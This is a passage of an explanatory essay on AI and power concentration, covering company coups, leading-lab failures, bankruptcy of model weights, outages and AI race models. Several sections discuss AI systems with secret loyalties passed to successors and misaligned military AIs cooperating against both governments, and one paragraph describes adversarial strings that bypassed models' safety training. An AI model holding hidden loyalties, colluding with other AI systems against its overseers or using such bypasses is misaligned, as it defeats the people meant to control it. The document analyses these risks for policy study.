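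The leader might also be a company that its own government can't control. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (June 2026), Cotra noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for the previous two years. That keeps any of them from having much power over the others. But if AI greatly accelerated AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in capability. Cotra sees a good chance that the company in front when AI matches human researchers would soon have systems vastly more powerful than anyone else's.

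The police and the army might then have to rely on that company's AI for protection, including from the AI itself. Cotra writes that if the company had trained the AI to obey the chief executive, the government might as well be full of foreign double agents. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and perhaps develop weapons that threatened the American military.

Keeping several companies level would avoid this, but a closer race leaves each of them less time for safety work. Cotra prefers two other measures, both of which would need outside inspectors:

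- Companies would have to sell access to any model they use internally. This would also let followers use the leader's best model for their own research.
- Companies would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop anyone secretly changing this.

The main objection is that governments are still much stronger than companies. In June 2026, a single American export-control order made Anthropic switch off its best public model. Christiano likewise accepts that a major power could pull ahead and easily win a war, but doubts that a company could. Kokotajlo answers that a company wouldn't need to fight its government if it could gain control of it through AI-enhanced lobbying and activism. A reader of Cotra's essay who goes by Linch thought it much more likely that the government would take over the AI companies, which would concentrate power in the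 state instead.

A company would find it even harder to outgrow the world economically. Davidson imagines one with a monopoly on frontier AI and $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the company would have to double its capital nine times, to $512 trillion, to overtake it. If its monopoly lasted another nine months, it would have to double its capital every month to finish in time. Davidson considers success unlikely but "surprisingly plausible", and has since become somewhat less sceptical.

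A small group could instead take control of whoever already leads in AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three dangers: AI workers that are loyal only to the head of an institution, AI with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. Their summary, also titled *AI-enabled coups*, suggests that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize the country with the leading AI first.

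### Putting a number on it

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by the pseudonymous author nonplus, estimates a roughly 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. Someone who gave the first assumption a 50 percent chance, and the second a 50 percent chance if the first holds, would put the chance that both hold and this outcome follows at about 6 percent.

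Most of the 23 percent comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and the head of a democracy allying with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8 percent, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. If this is right, a democracy that leads in AI could increase the danger by faltering and letting an autocracy overtake it. But staying ahead wouldn't remove the danger, because the other large route starts inside a democracy.

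These figures are the author's judgements, combining gut estimates of the totals with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a question into parts helps readers see where they disagree, but it doesn't supply evidence about any of the parts. Small changes in the guesses can also change the result a lot. If a route to power has three steps and each has a 50 percent chance, the route has a 12.5 percent chance. Raising each guess to 60 percent brings it to nearly 22 percent. No one has controlled a superintelligent AI, so there is no record to check the guesses against, and nonplus describes the ranges around them as wide.

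### Could a dominant actor still fail?

Dominance based on better technology might not last. Davidson expects technology to reach its limits eventually, at which point the leader would stop improving and other countries could catch up. The leader could stay dominant by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead. Nearly all of the sun's energy is there, since less than a billionth of it reaches the Earth. A country that produced 90 percent of world output and took 90 percent of the solar system's energy would keep that share even after everyone else had equally good technology. Other countries might not let it take so much.

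Past rulers also depended on other people. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* cites soldiers who could refuse an order and officials who could delay one. AI agents might be far more loyal. That would remove one of the usual ways regimes fall, but it would also make it much more important whom the AI obeys.

Succession is a weak point. If the AI obeys one person, someone has to decide what happens when that person dies or becomes unfit to rule. If it obeys whoever holds a certain office, rivals will fight over the office. If it keeps following a dead ruler's instructions, nobody may have the authority to change them.

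The winners could also turn on one another. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the world economy, 51 of whom join together and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. He thinks a shared ideology might hold the group together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. Neither would help much if the winners were fighting for control of the government.

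An insider might take control without any open struggle. Davidson and colleagues worry that AI systems with secret loyalties could help someone stage a coup. Such loyalties could also serve a dominant ruler's deputy, or an engineer who helps to train the AI. If AI systems trained their successors, a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next. Taking control would be easier if one system ran the army, the police and the economy, because the insider would need to corrupt only that system. Using several independent systems would make this harder, but would also give more people a chance to build a rival centre of power.

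The ruler might also lose control to the AI. Cotra warns that if the American and Chinese militaries both came to depend on badly misaligned AI, the two sets of systems might cooperate against both governments, even if the systems had different goals. A dominant actor that relied on its AI for everything would face the same danger, and no outside power could help.

Less dramatic mistakes could also last a long time. A government that depends on its people's work and taxes has a reason to notice when they are suffering. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this pressure weakens as AI replaces people in the economy and the state, and that people could lose their influence in a way that is effectively irreversible. This loss could happen without anyone seizing power. A dominant actor would also have no competitor whose better results might reveal its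 mistakes.

Correcting such an actor would take people with enough power to overrule it. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Qureshi in a December 2025 interview that she favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. Both measures need to come before anyone is dominant, because an actor that already controlled all the advanced AI could refuse to share it. People who saw it making a terrible mistake might then have no way to stop it.

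## When a leading company fails

A leading AI company can fail for ordinary reasons, such as running out of money, losing its staff all at once, or ceasing to serve its users. As of December 2026, no company that has led the field has collapsed, but OpenAI has come under severe strain twice, once over who controlled it and once over money.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board governed the non-profit that controlled the company, and its duty was to a mission rather than to investors. Axios reported that Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, heard the news one minute before the public. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned that evening.

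Investors and staff spent the weekend trying to bring Altman back. On Sunday night the talks failed, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although he had voted to dismiss Altman. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI, and the board had told managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

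Reuters reported that the board also asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to replace Altman and perhaps merge the two companies, and that he declined both. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back, and most of its members left.

ChatGPT kept running throughout, and hardly anyone moved to Microsoft. But the staff's threat to leave was credible, because Microsoft had the chips and a licence to use OpenAI's models. Nadella said that week that Microsoft could carry on the work alone if OpenAI disappeared. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't make the staff stay. If they had left, it would have kept the OpenAI name and the model weights but lost nearly everyone who knew how to build the next model.

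Employees had a financial reason to sign the letter, so it isn't simple evidence of loyalty to Altman. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the staff stood to lose a lot of money if the company broke up. It's also unclear whether the crisis was about safety. A law firm's review concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the company's finances.

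### OpenAI's fundraising in late 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. In late October it cut the valuation to $1.25 trillion and then the target to about $20 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, cites a Financial Times report that some investors had reduced their commitments as AI shares fell. Investors from the United Arab Emirates were likely to be the largest backers, and OpenAI would get an option to lease computing capacity in the region. Tangermann (2026), in *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had raised less than half of the original $30 billion. The smaller round was still open on 1 December, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026).

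Anthropic had no such difficulty. Its shares began trading on 19 November, and the public offering raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies, for a total of $119.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). According to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, half a trillion more than the valuation OpenAI was seeking from investors.

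"The biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI," an investor in both companies told the Financial Times, as Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*. An adviser to wealthy people said that none of their clients wanted to join OpenAI's funding round. Investors also complained about OpenAI's figures. In September, OpenAI put its annualised revenue (a short period's sales scaled up to a full year) at $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier.

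OpenAI's operating loss was about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, more than Anthropic's total operating losses since its founding. The comparison works only for operating losses, because Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 at $104 billion. Anthropic roughly broke even on its operations in the second and third quarters, so most of that net loss probably comes from accounting charges that rose with its valuation rather than from spending.

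Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, says OpenAI delayed its share listing to 2027 because of Anthropic's listing, but the dates don't fit. The New York Times reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027 and that SpaceX's listing that month was a major consideration. In August OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees not to worry if Anthropic listed first.

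Altman gave a different reason in September. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports an interview in which he called it "an ill-advised moment" to list the company because of growing concerns about AI safety. He said that OpenAI had discussed pausing at new levels of capability and might need to make decisions that weren't obviously good for shareholders. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reports that he was happy to do that work as a private company.

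The safety reason for the delay is plausible, because outside shareholders could object to a costly pause. It was also given before the fundraising trouble was public. But it can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI was already considering a delay in June for market reasons. Anthropic faced the same safety concerns and went ahead with its listing. Amodei called for slower AI development on the weekend of Altman's interview, and Anthropic listed ten weeks later.

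The immediate danger for OpenAI is losing its leading position, not collapse. Kitson notes that OpenAI raised $122 billion earlier in 2026, which would cover about nine quarters of operating losses at the latest rate. This is only a rough guide, because operating losses differ from cash spent and may grow. OpenAI says it has 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly 100 million of them paying, and forecasts that revenue will triple to $105 billion in 2027. But if investors keep preferring Anthropic, the funding loop that once helped OpenAI will help Anthropic instead.

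### Lenders and suppliers

If a leading lab ran out of money, the companies that had built data centres for it would suffer losses early. In 2025, for example, Oracle agreed to provide OpenAI with about $300 billion of computing over five years, and it has borrowed heavily to build the capacity.

Suppose a cloud company builds a $10 billion data centre for one lab, using $2 billion of its own money and an $8 billion loan. Then the lab fails and stops paying rent.

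| | The lab fails alone | The whole industry shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| What the data centre is now worth | $9 billion | $5 billion |
| Cloud company's loss | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Lender's loss | Nothing | $3 billion |

Spreading its loans protects a lender from the failure of one lab, but not from a fall in demand across the industry. If one lab fails and others still want chips, they take over its data centre space and the lender gets its money back. If demand has fallen everywhere, nobody wants the space at the old price. A lender with ten such loans to different cloud companies would then lose $30 billion, because all ten data centres would lose value together.

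A failure could also cause the bust. If the leader couldn't earn enough to pay for its chips, lenders might doubt that anyone else could, and charge other labs higher interest or refuse to lend to them. A rival that was financially sound the week before might then be unable to refinance its debts. Chips make this worse because they age fast, so the lender's collateral loses value while the courts decide who owns what.

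A lot of the money at stake is borrowed. In December 2025 the Bank of England cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could pass $5 trillion in five years, with about half coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt.

Suppliers have also become shareholders. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, TSMC, Google and Microsoft bought the $26 billion of shares that Anthropic sold privately. If Anthropic failed, they would lose the value of those shares and some of their sales. The lost sales would matter more. Nvidia and Microsoft alone were worth about $7.4 trillion in November, so losing the entire $26 billion would be minor for the group, whereas Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion of compute.

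Who bears the risk depends on how binding these spending commitments are. Critics complain that some of OpenAI's are non-binding. Being able to cancel makes OpenAI safer, because it can cut spending before it runs out of money, but a cancellation would leave the supplier with a half-used data centre.

### Bailouts

In November 2025, Friar suggested that a federal "backstop" could make it cheaper to finance chips. She withdrew the remark, and Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that America had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place.

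That reasoning works for a single failure but not if lenders stop funding all five. The Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopoly, wants governments to plan for the wider failure. Its *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, by Sherer, urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands to rescue large technology companies. *Brace for Impact*, which the institute wrote with the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, examines weaknesses in the financial system that could turn an AI crash into a financial crisis, and proposes steps to limit the damage and keep ordinary people from paying for it.

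The case for refusing bailouts is that expecting one leads a lab to borrow more before any crash. Suppose lenders think a lab has a 10 percent chance of failing in a year, and that they would lose half their money if it did. They would charge about five percentage points of extra interest to cover the risk. If they expected the government to repay them, they would charge nothing extra, and the lab would borrow more, which would make it more likely to need a rescue.

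A government that has promised not to bail out a leading AI company may still do so if hospitals, banks and its own offices depend on it. It could keep the service running without saving the owners. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, American regulators protected every depositor and let the shareholders lose their money. They could act over a weekend because the law already gave them the power to take over a failed bank. Large banks must also file plans for their own orderly failure. No similar system exists for AI labs, so officials would have to choose between a rescue and an ordinary bankruptcy, which might take months.

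### Everyone on one supplier

Suppose five suppliers each serve a fifth of all users, and each fails 1 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all users lose service at once in a given period is 0.01 to the fifth power, or one in ten billion. If everyone uses one supplier with the same failure rate, that chance is 1 percent. The average user is without service 1 percent of the time in both cases.

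Concentration matters because harm may grow faster than the number of users affected. A hospital whose AI service fails can send patients elsewhere, but not if every nearby hospital has the same problem. If the harm rises with the square of the share of users affected, the single supplier causes nearly five times as much expected harm as the five independent ones.

Real AI suppliers don't fail independently. Suppose all five use the same cloud, which fails 0.1 percent of the time, and each also fails on its own 0.9 percent of the time. Each supplier still fails about 1 percent of the time.

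| Arrangement | Chance that everyone loses service at once | Share of time a typical user is without service |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent suppliers | 1 in 10 billion | 1% |
| Five suppliers on a shared cloud | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1% |
| One supplier | 1 in 100 | 1% |

If the suppliers share a tenth of their failures, a total outage becomes about ten million times as likely. Each supplier's own record would be nearly the same as before, so nobody could see the danger from those records.

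Outages of AI services have come from both kinds of fault:

| Date | What went wrong | AI services affected |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2024 | New monitoring software overloaded OpenAI's systems | OpenAI's services, for more than four hours |
| 26 December 2024 | A Microsoft data centre lost power | OpenAI's services |
| 10 June 2025 | A routine update cut OpenAI's chips off from the network | OpenAI's services, for more than ten hours |
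| 20 October 2025 | Amazon's cloud failed in Virginia | Perplexity, an AI search engine, among many other services |
| 18 November 2025 | A file at the internet company Cloudflare grew too large | ChatGPT and Claude |

The Cloudflare outage is the clearest example of hidden dependence. OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors with separate models, but many people reached both through Cloudflare's network. A customer who kept a Claude account in case ChatGPT failed could have lost access to both that morning.

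Users can also spread a failure by switching to rival services. On 4 June 2024 ChatGPT went down for several hours, and Claude and Perplexity had trouble the same day. TechCrunch suggested that people leaving ChatGPT had overloaded the other two services. Suppose a lab that handles 40 percent of all requests fails, and its rivals can each handle 10 percent more than their current load. The rivals already serve the other 60 percent of requests, so they can take on only another 6 percent of the total, and most of the failed lab's requests would go unanswered.

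OpenAI used about 28 percent of the compute of the five leading developers at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates. If half of that was serving customers and OpenAI had failed, its four rivals would have needed to free about a fifth of their own compute to replace it. They might not have had to, because the chips OpenAI rented would still have existed and the cloud companies could have rented them to someone else. How quickly users got service back would have depended on how fast the companies could agree new contracts and install new models.

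Models from different companies can share flaws as well as equipment. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of odd text that bypassed the models' safety training. The strings also often worked on OpenAI's and Google's models. They worked only about 2 percent of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2, so using a different model gave some protection.

The *International AI Safety Report* warned in its January 2025 edition that a flaw in a widely used general-purpose model could cause simultaneous failures across many sectors, but it didn't estimate how likely such a failure is. The February 2026 edition has a narrower scope and no separate section on single points of failure. Its chapters on systemic risk cover jobs and human autonomy.

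The recorded outages lasted hours, so they are better evidence of common causes than of the harm from a permanent loss. Users can wait a few hours, but if a lab closed for good, companies would have to rewrite and retest every program built around its models. They might get little warning, since even a lab that is in no trouble can withdraw access quickly. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding start-up Windsurf, Anthropic cut Windsurf's direct access to most Claude models with less than five days' notice.

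One large supplier can still be the better choice if it is much more reliable. If it failed 0.1 percent of the time, users would lose a tenth as much service on average as with five suppliers that each failed 1 percent of the time. A customer deciding for itself would probably choose the large supplier, and would have no reason to count the extra harm that comes from everyone else making the same choice.

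### Who would hold the weights

A failing lab's model weights would be easy to copy and valuable to sell. The weights of a frontier model might also be dangerous if misused. No frontier lab has gone through bankruptcy, so no court has decided how to handle such a model.

Under American law, a bankrupt company's property passes to an estate. A trustee, or the company's own managers under a judge's supervision, must preserve its value for the creditors. The weights would almost certainly count as property. Whether copyright covers them is unsettled, but trade-secret law can protect them while they stay secret. The duty to creditors therefore gives a trustee a reason to guard the weights rather than publish them, and to sell them to the highest bidder.

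Shares in a leading lab have already been sold through a bankruptcy. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX owned about 8 percent of Anthropic when it collapsed in 2022. Its estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, and the largest buyer was a company owned by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund. CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers for national security reasons. The shares carried no voting rights and gave no access to the models, so the stakes were much lower than in a sale of model weights.

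The closest example of a failed company selling dangerous or sensitive information is 23andMe, a genetic-testing company that filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with the data of about 15 million people. American law restricts the sale of personal data if it would break the company's privacy policy, and the court appointed an ombudsman to examine the sale. More than two dozen states sued over it. A non-profit led by the company's co-founder outbid the drug company Regeneron, paying $305 million, and promised to keep the privacy policy. The law provides no similar ombudsman for the sale of a dangerous AI model.

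Other laws would still apply. A trustee must run the business in line with state law, and in *Midlantic National Bank* (1986) the Supreme Court held that a trustee can't abandon property in breach of state rules that protect the public from identified hazards. That case was about toxic waste. A judge might extend the ruling to model weights, but none has had to decide whether it applies to them.

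California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights. A bankrupt lab that kept operating would probably still have to comply, but a buyer of its finished weights might not, because the law defines a developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or begun to. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 transferred the duties to anyone who bought the full rights to a model. Governor Kathy Hochul later agreed to changes that brought New York's law closer to California's.

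If the buyer were foreign, the US government could review and block the sale under its powers over foreign takeovers, which also cover bankruptcy sales. It could also use export controls, as Anthropic found in June 2026. Both powers can stop a sale, but neither makes anyone responsible for guarding the weights afterwards.

A company that already has a licence is in a stronger position than an ordinary customer. If a bankrupt company tries to cancel a licence to its intellectual property, the licensee can usually keep its existing rights, though it can't demand improvements. Under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, so it could probably keep using them if OpenAI went bankrupt. Most businesses only buy access to a model on the lab's servers. If a bankrupt lab ended that service, they could claim damages, but they would have to wait with the other unpaid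 creditors.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have published a plan for who would guard its weights in a bankruptcy. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company", but this promise was about not deleting old models, and it expires just when someone else would have to take custody of them.

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. It isn't settled how much that purpose would count against creditors' claims if the company became insolvent. A buyer of the model weights alone would not be bound by that purpose unless the sale agreement included it.

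Safety staff have even less protection. No law requires a failing lab to keep them, and California employees can leave at any time. A promise of resources to a safety team isn't a debt, either. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on controlling superintelligent AI. The team broke up in May 2024, after its two leaders left, even though the company was growing fast. A lab without cash would find such promises harder to keep, and a buyer could get the model without the people who knew its hidden faults.

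Nuclear power already has settled rules for the failure of a reactor's owner. In the United States, the owner must set aside money for closing the reactor, and nobody can take over the operating licence without the regulator's consent. A utility can therefore go bankrupt without leaving its reactor unguarded or selling it to an unsuitable buyer. A similar rule for AI might require a lab, while it is still financially healthy, to reserve enough money to guard its weights for a year and to name an approved custodian.

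### Who buys what is left

A failed lab's chips, staff and models are most likely to go to rivals, because rivals can use them immediately. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, expects this to make the industry more concentrated. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), he argues that a bust like the railroads' could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

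After a financial panic in 1893, companies with about a quarter of America's railway track went into receivership. Bankers led by J. P. Morgan reorganised many of them into larger systems. The railways kept running, but far fewer people controlled them. By 1906 about seven groups controlled roughly two-thirds of the track.

The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained in 1992 why busts favour whoever still has cash. Suppose a failed lab's equipment is worth $10 billion to any company that can run it. If three healthy rivals bid, the price should come close to $10 billion. If just one rival has cash, it needs to bid only slightly more than an outsider would pay, perhaps $4 billion. Its competitors' weakness then gives it a $6 billion bargain at the creditors' expense.

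Competition law may not stop a rival from buying a failing company. American merger rules let a company defend an otherwise harmful takeover by showing that the target is about to fail, can't realistically reorganise and has no other acceptable buyer. These conditions are hard to meet in a boom but become much easier to meet in a bust. A rival may also not need to buy the company. Microsoft, for example, got most of Inflection's staff through a licensing deal.

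A failure could instead open the market. A leading lab holds chips and researchers that new companies can't get, and its failure would release them. When telecommunications companies collapsed after 2000, they left behind far more fibre-optic cable than anyone was using, and the cheap capacity helped a later generation of internet companies. Because California doesn't enforce non-competes, a failed lab's researchers there could immediately join or start a competitor.

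A failure could raise or lower concentration. Suppose five labs hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent of the industry's compute, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,250, and the largest one fails.

| Who gets the failed lab's compute | Index afterwards |
|---|---|
| The second-largest lab takes all of it | 3,750 |
| The four surviving labs share it equally | 2,625 |
| Three new labs share it equally | 1,650 |

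Which of these happens depends mainly on whether new labs can raise money. If one badly managed leader fails while investors are still enthusiastic, its researchers can find backers and its chips can go to newcomers. In a general bust, investors turn away from new labs just as the equipment becomes cheap. Chips also lose their value in a few years, whereas the fibre could sit unused in the ground until somebody needed it.

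A newcomer would also have to deal with the cloud companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so if either failed, most of its compute would go back to the owners. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta own much of the world's AI compute and develop models themselves. They could rent the chips to new labs, as they do now, or keep them.

The market in late 2026 was somewhere between these cases. AI shares had fallen and OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion, but Anthropic had just taken in more than five times that amount. If OpenAI had failed that autumn, Anthropic and a few of the largest technology companies would have been among the few buyers with enough cash to buy quickly.

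## Safety when the lead shrinks

The leading AI company can pause to test a new model and still release it first only if the tests take less time than its lead. Many people who worry about AI disasters therefore want that company to have a comfortable lead. They see a shrinking lead as dangerous even when no company fails and every service keeps running.

### The race model

*Racing to the precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), turns this argument into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

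A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team wins. Its safety in equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, depends on Δ, its lead in capability over the second team:

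s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

The formula comes from the second team's choice. To win, that team must cut its precautions to slightly more than Δ below the leader's, so its AI would work with probability of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets an outcome worth 1 − e with probability s. The two options are equally good when s = Δ/e. If the leader were any safer, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and winning.

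With e at 0.5, a large and a small lead give very different results:

| | Large lead | Small lead |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in capability (Δ) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Leader's safety (s) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance of disaster | 20% | 80% |

If the leader with the small lead tried to be as safe as the other leader, at 0.8, the second team could win with a safety of just under 0.7. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.4 to the second team (0.8 × 0.5), so it would race. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader could be completely safe.

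These leads are in units of precaution, not months. With a lead of 0.4, the leader can take 0.4 more precaution than the second team, on the scale from 0 to 1, before the second team draws level.

The pressure on the leader to cut corners depends on the second team's enmity rather than the leader's own. Armstrong and colleagues assume every team has the same enmity, but if it differed, a leader that hardly minded losing would still have to cut corners to stay ahead of a rival that minded a lot.

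### More teams, more enmity, more information

To find the risk before anyone knows how large the lead will be, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners, and the risk is lower. With μ at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
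|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity raises the risk in every column. Extra teams do too, because they shrink the average gap between the best two teams, from a third of μ with two teams to a sixth with five.

As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

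The surprising result is that teams are safest when they don't know how capable any team is, including their own. A team that knows the race is close has a reason to cut corners on safety, since doing so could decide who wins.

All the teams would gain from a binding agreement to be safe. Under a payoff formula from *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), two teams with maximum enmity and full information each expect a payoff of one sixth when μ is 1. If both took full precautions, each would expect one half. But whichever team was behind could then win by taking slightly less care. A windfall clause, a company's promise to share extreme profits widely, might weaken this temptation by making losing less bad.

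The model supports concentration, because the risk of disaster in it is lowest when there are few teams and the leader is far ahead. But it assumes that the winner's success is good for the winner and no worse than a disaster for anyone else. It leaves out the possibility that the winner uses a safe, obedient AI to dominate everyone.

### What later models change

Later work broadly supports the result about extra teams. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry into more firms moves a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

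Models differ more on whether a large enough risk would stop the race. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a careless developer risks only its own earnings, so a high risk gives it a reason to be careful. But a disaster from powerful AI would hit everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that when the harm is shared, players race however large the catastrophe is, because holding back doesn't protect them from a rival's mistake.

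*Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that a firm's incentive to stop depends on how fast the risk grows as models advance. A firm has a reason to stop if the present models carry a 1 percent yearly chance of disaster and the next ones would carry 5 percent, but not if the present models already carry 20 percent and the next ones would be no worse. When the danger persists after firms stop advancing, raising the risk at every level of capability makes them race for longer, since they have less of a future to protect. In the paper's simpler version, where stopping removes the danger, a higher risk always shortens the race.

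Followers have more reason to race than leaders do. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a player that races has an 85 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe if it wins, and one that pauses is completely safe. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W. Suppose the leader would win 90 percent of the time if both paused. The leader then has no reason to race as long as the follower pauses, whatever the value of W. But if the follower could raise its chance of winning from 10 to 50 percent by racing, it would race whenever W was above about 0.19.

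*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern among human players. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players in general also responded to their opponent's last move. Because this was a game, the result is better evidence about how people react to losing than about how a company with lawyers and a safety team would behave.

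*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment. The chance of disaster depends on how far the frontier is ahead of what safety research can handle. In the pattern called pacing, the follower always races. The leader races to a certain distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until either safety research or the follower catches up. The leader can therefore pause for at most about six months if the follower is six months behind, or one month if the follower is one month behind.

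*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also summarises a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. The 2013 model found that information is dangerous, but its teams each choose only once, so knowing that the race is close only tempts them to cut corners. When firms can respond to each other over time, each needs to see that its rival is holding back before it will do the same.

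### Would the leader spend its lead on safety?

In the 2013 model, a leader can use a large lead only to be careful. A real company could use it to raise prices, sign up customers or get further ahead. Anthropic's Dario Amodei acknowledges part of this problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that a careful leader can pull other companies towards better practices, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

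The leader may also misjudge how far ahead it is. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail range from about three to ten months, and companies don't announce everything they have built. If a leader believes it is six months ahead and spends four of them on testing, a rival that is two months behind will overtake it. If the leader instead overestimates its rivals, it will skip tests it had time for.

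Extra time doesn't help much if the leader is running the wrong tests. In the model, a team knows exactly how safe its AI is, but a real developer might believe its AI is 95 percent safe when the true figure is 70. Close rivals can check each other, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 when they tested each other's AI models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. A company that is far ahead has no equal to test its models, and outsiders can examine only what it lets them see.

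### What the labs have done

The best evidence that rivals affect safety comes from the labs' own policies. When OpenAI revised its framework for handling dangerous capabilities in April 2025, it said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change, and to make it only if that didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

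Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. According to the magazine, Anthropic promised in its new policy to delay development if its leaders both thought it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

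Reported testing times have also fallen. OpenAI spent about six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, when no public model was close. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days, and linked the change to competition. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both explanations may be true, and the number of days spent on tests doesn't show how much they would catch.

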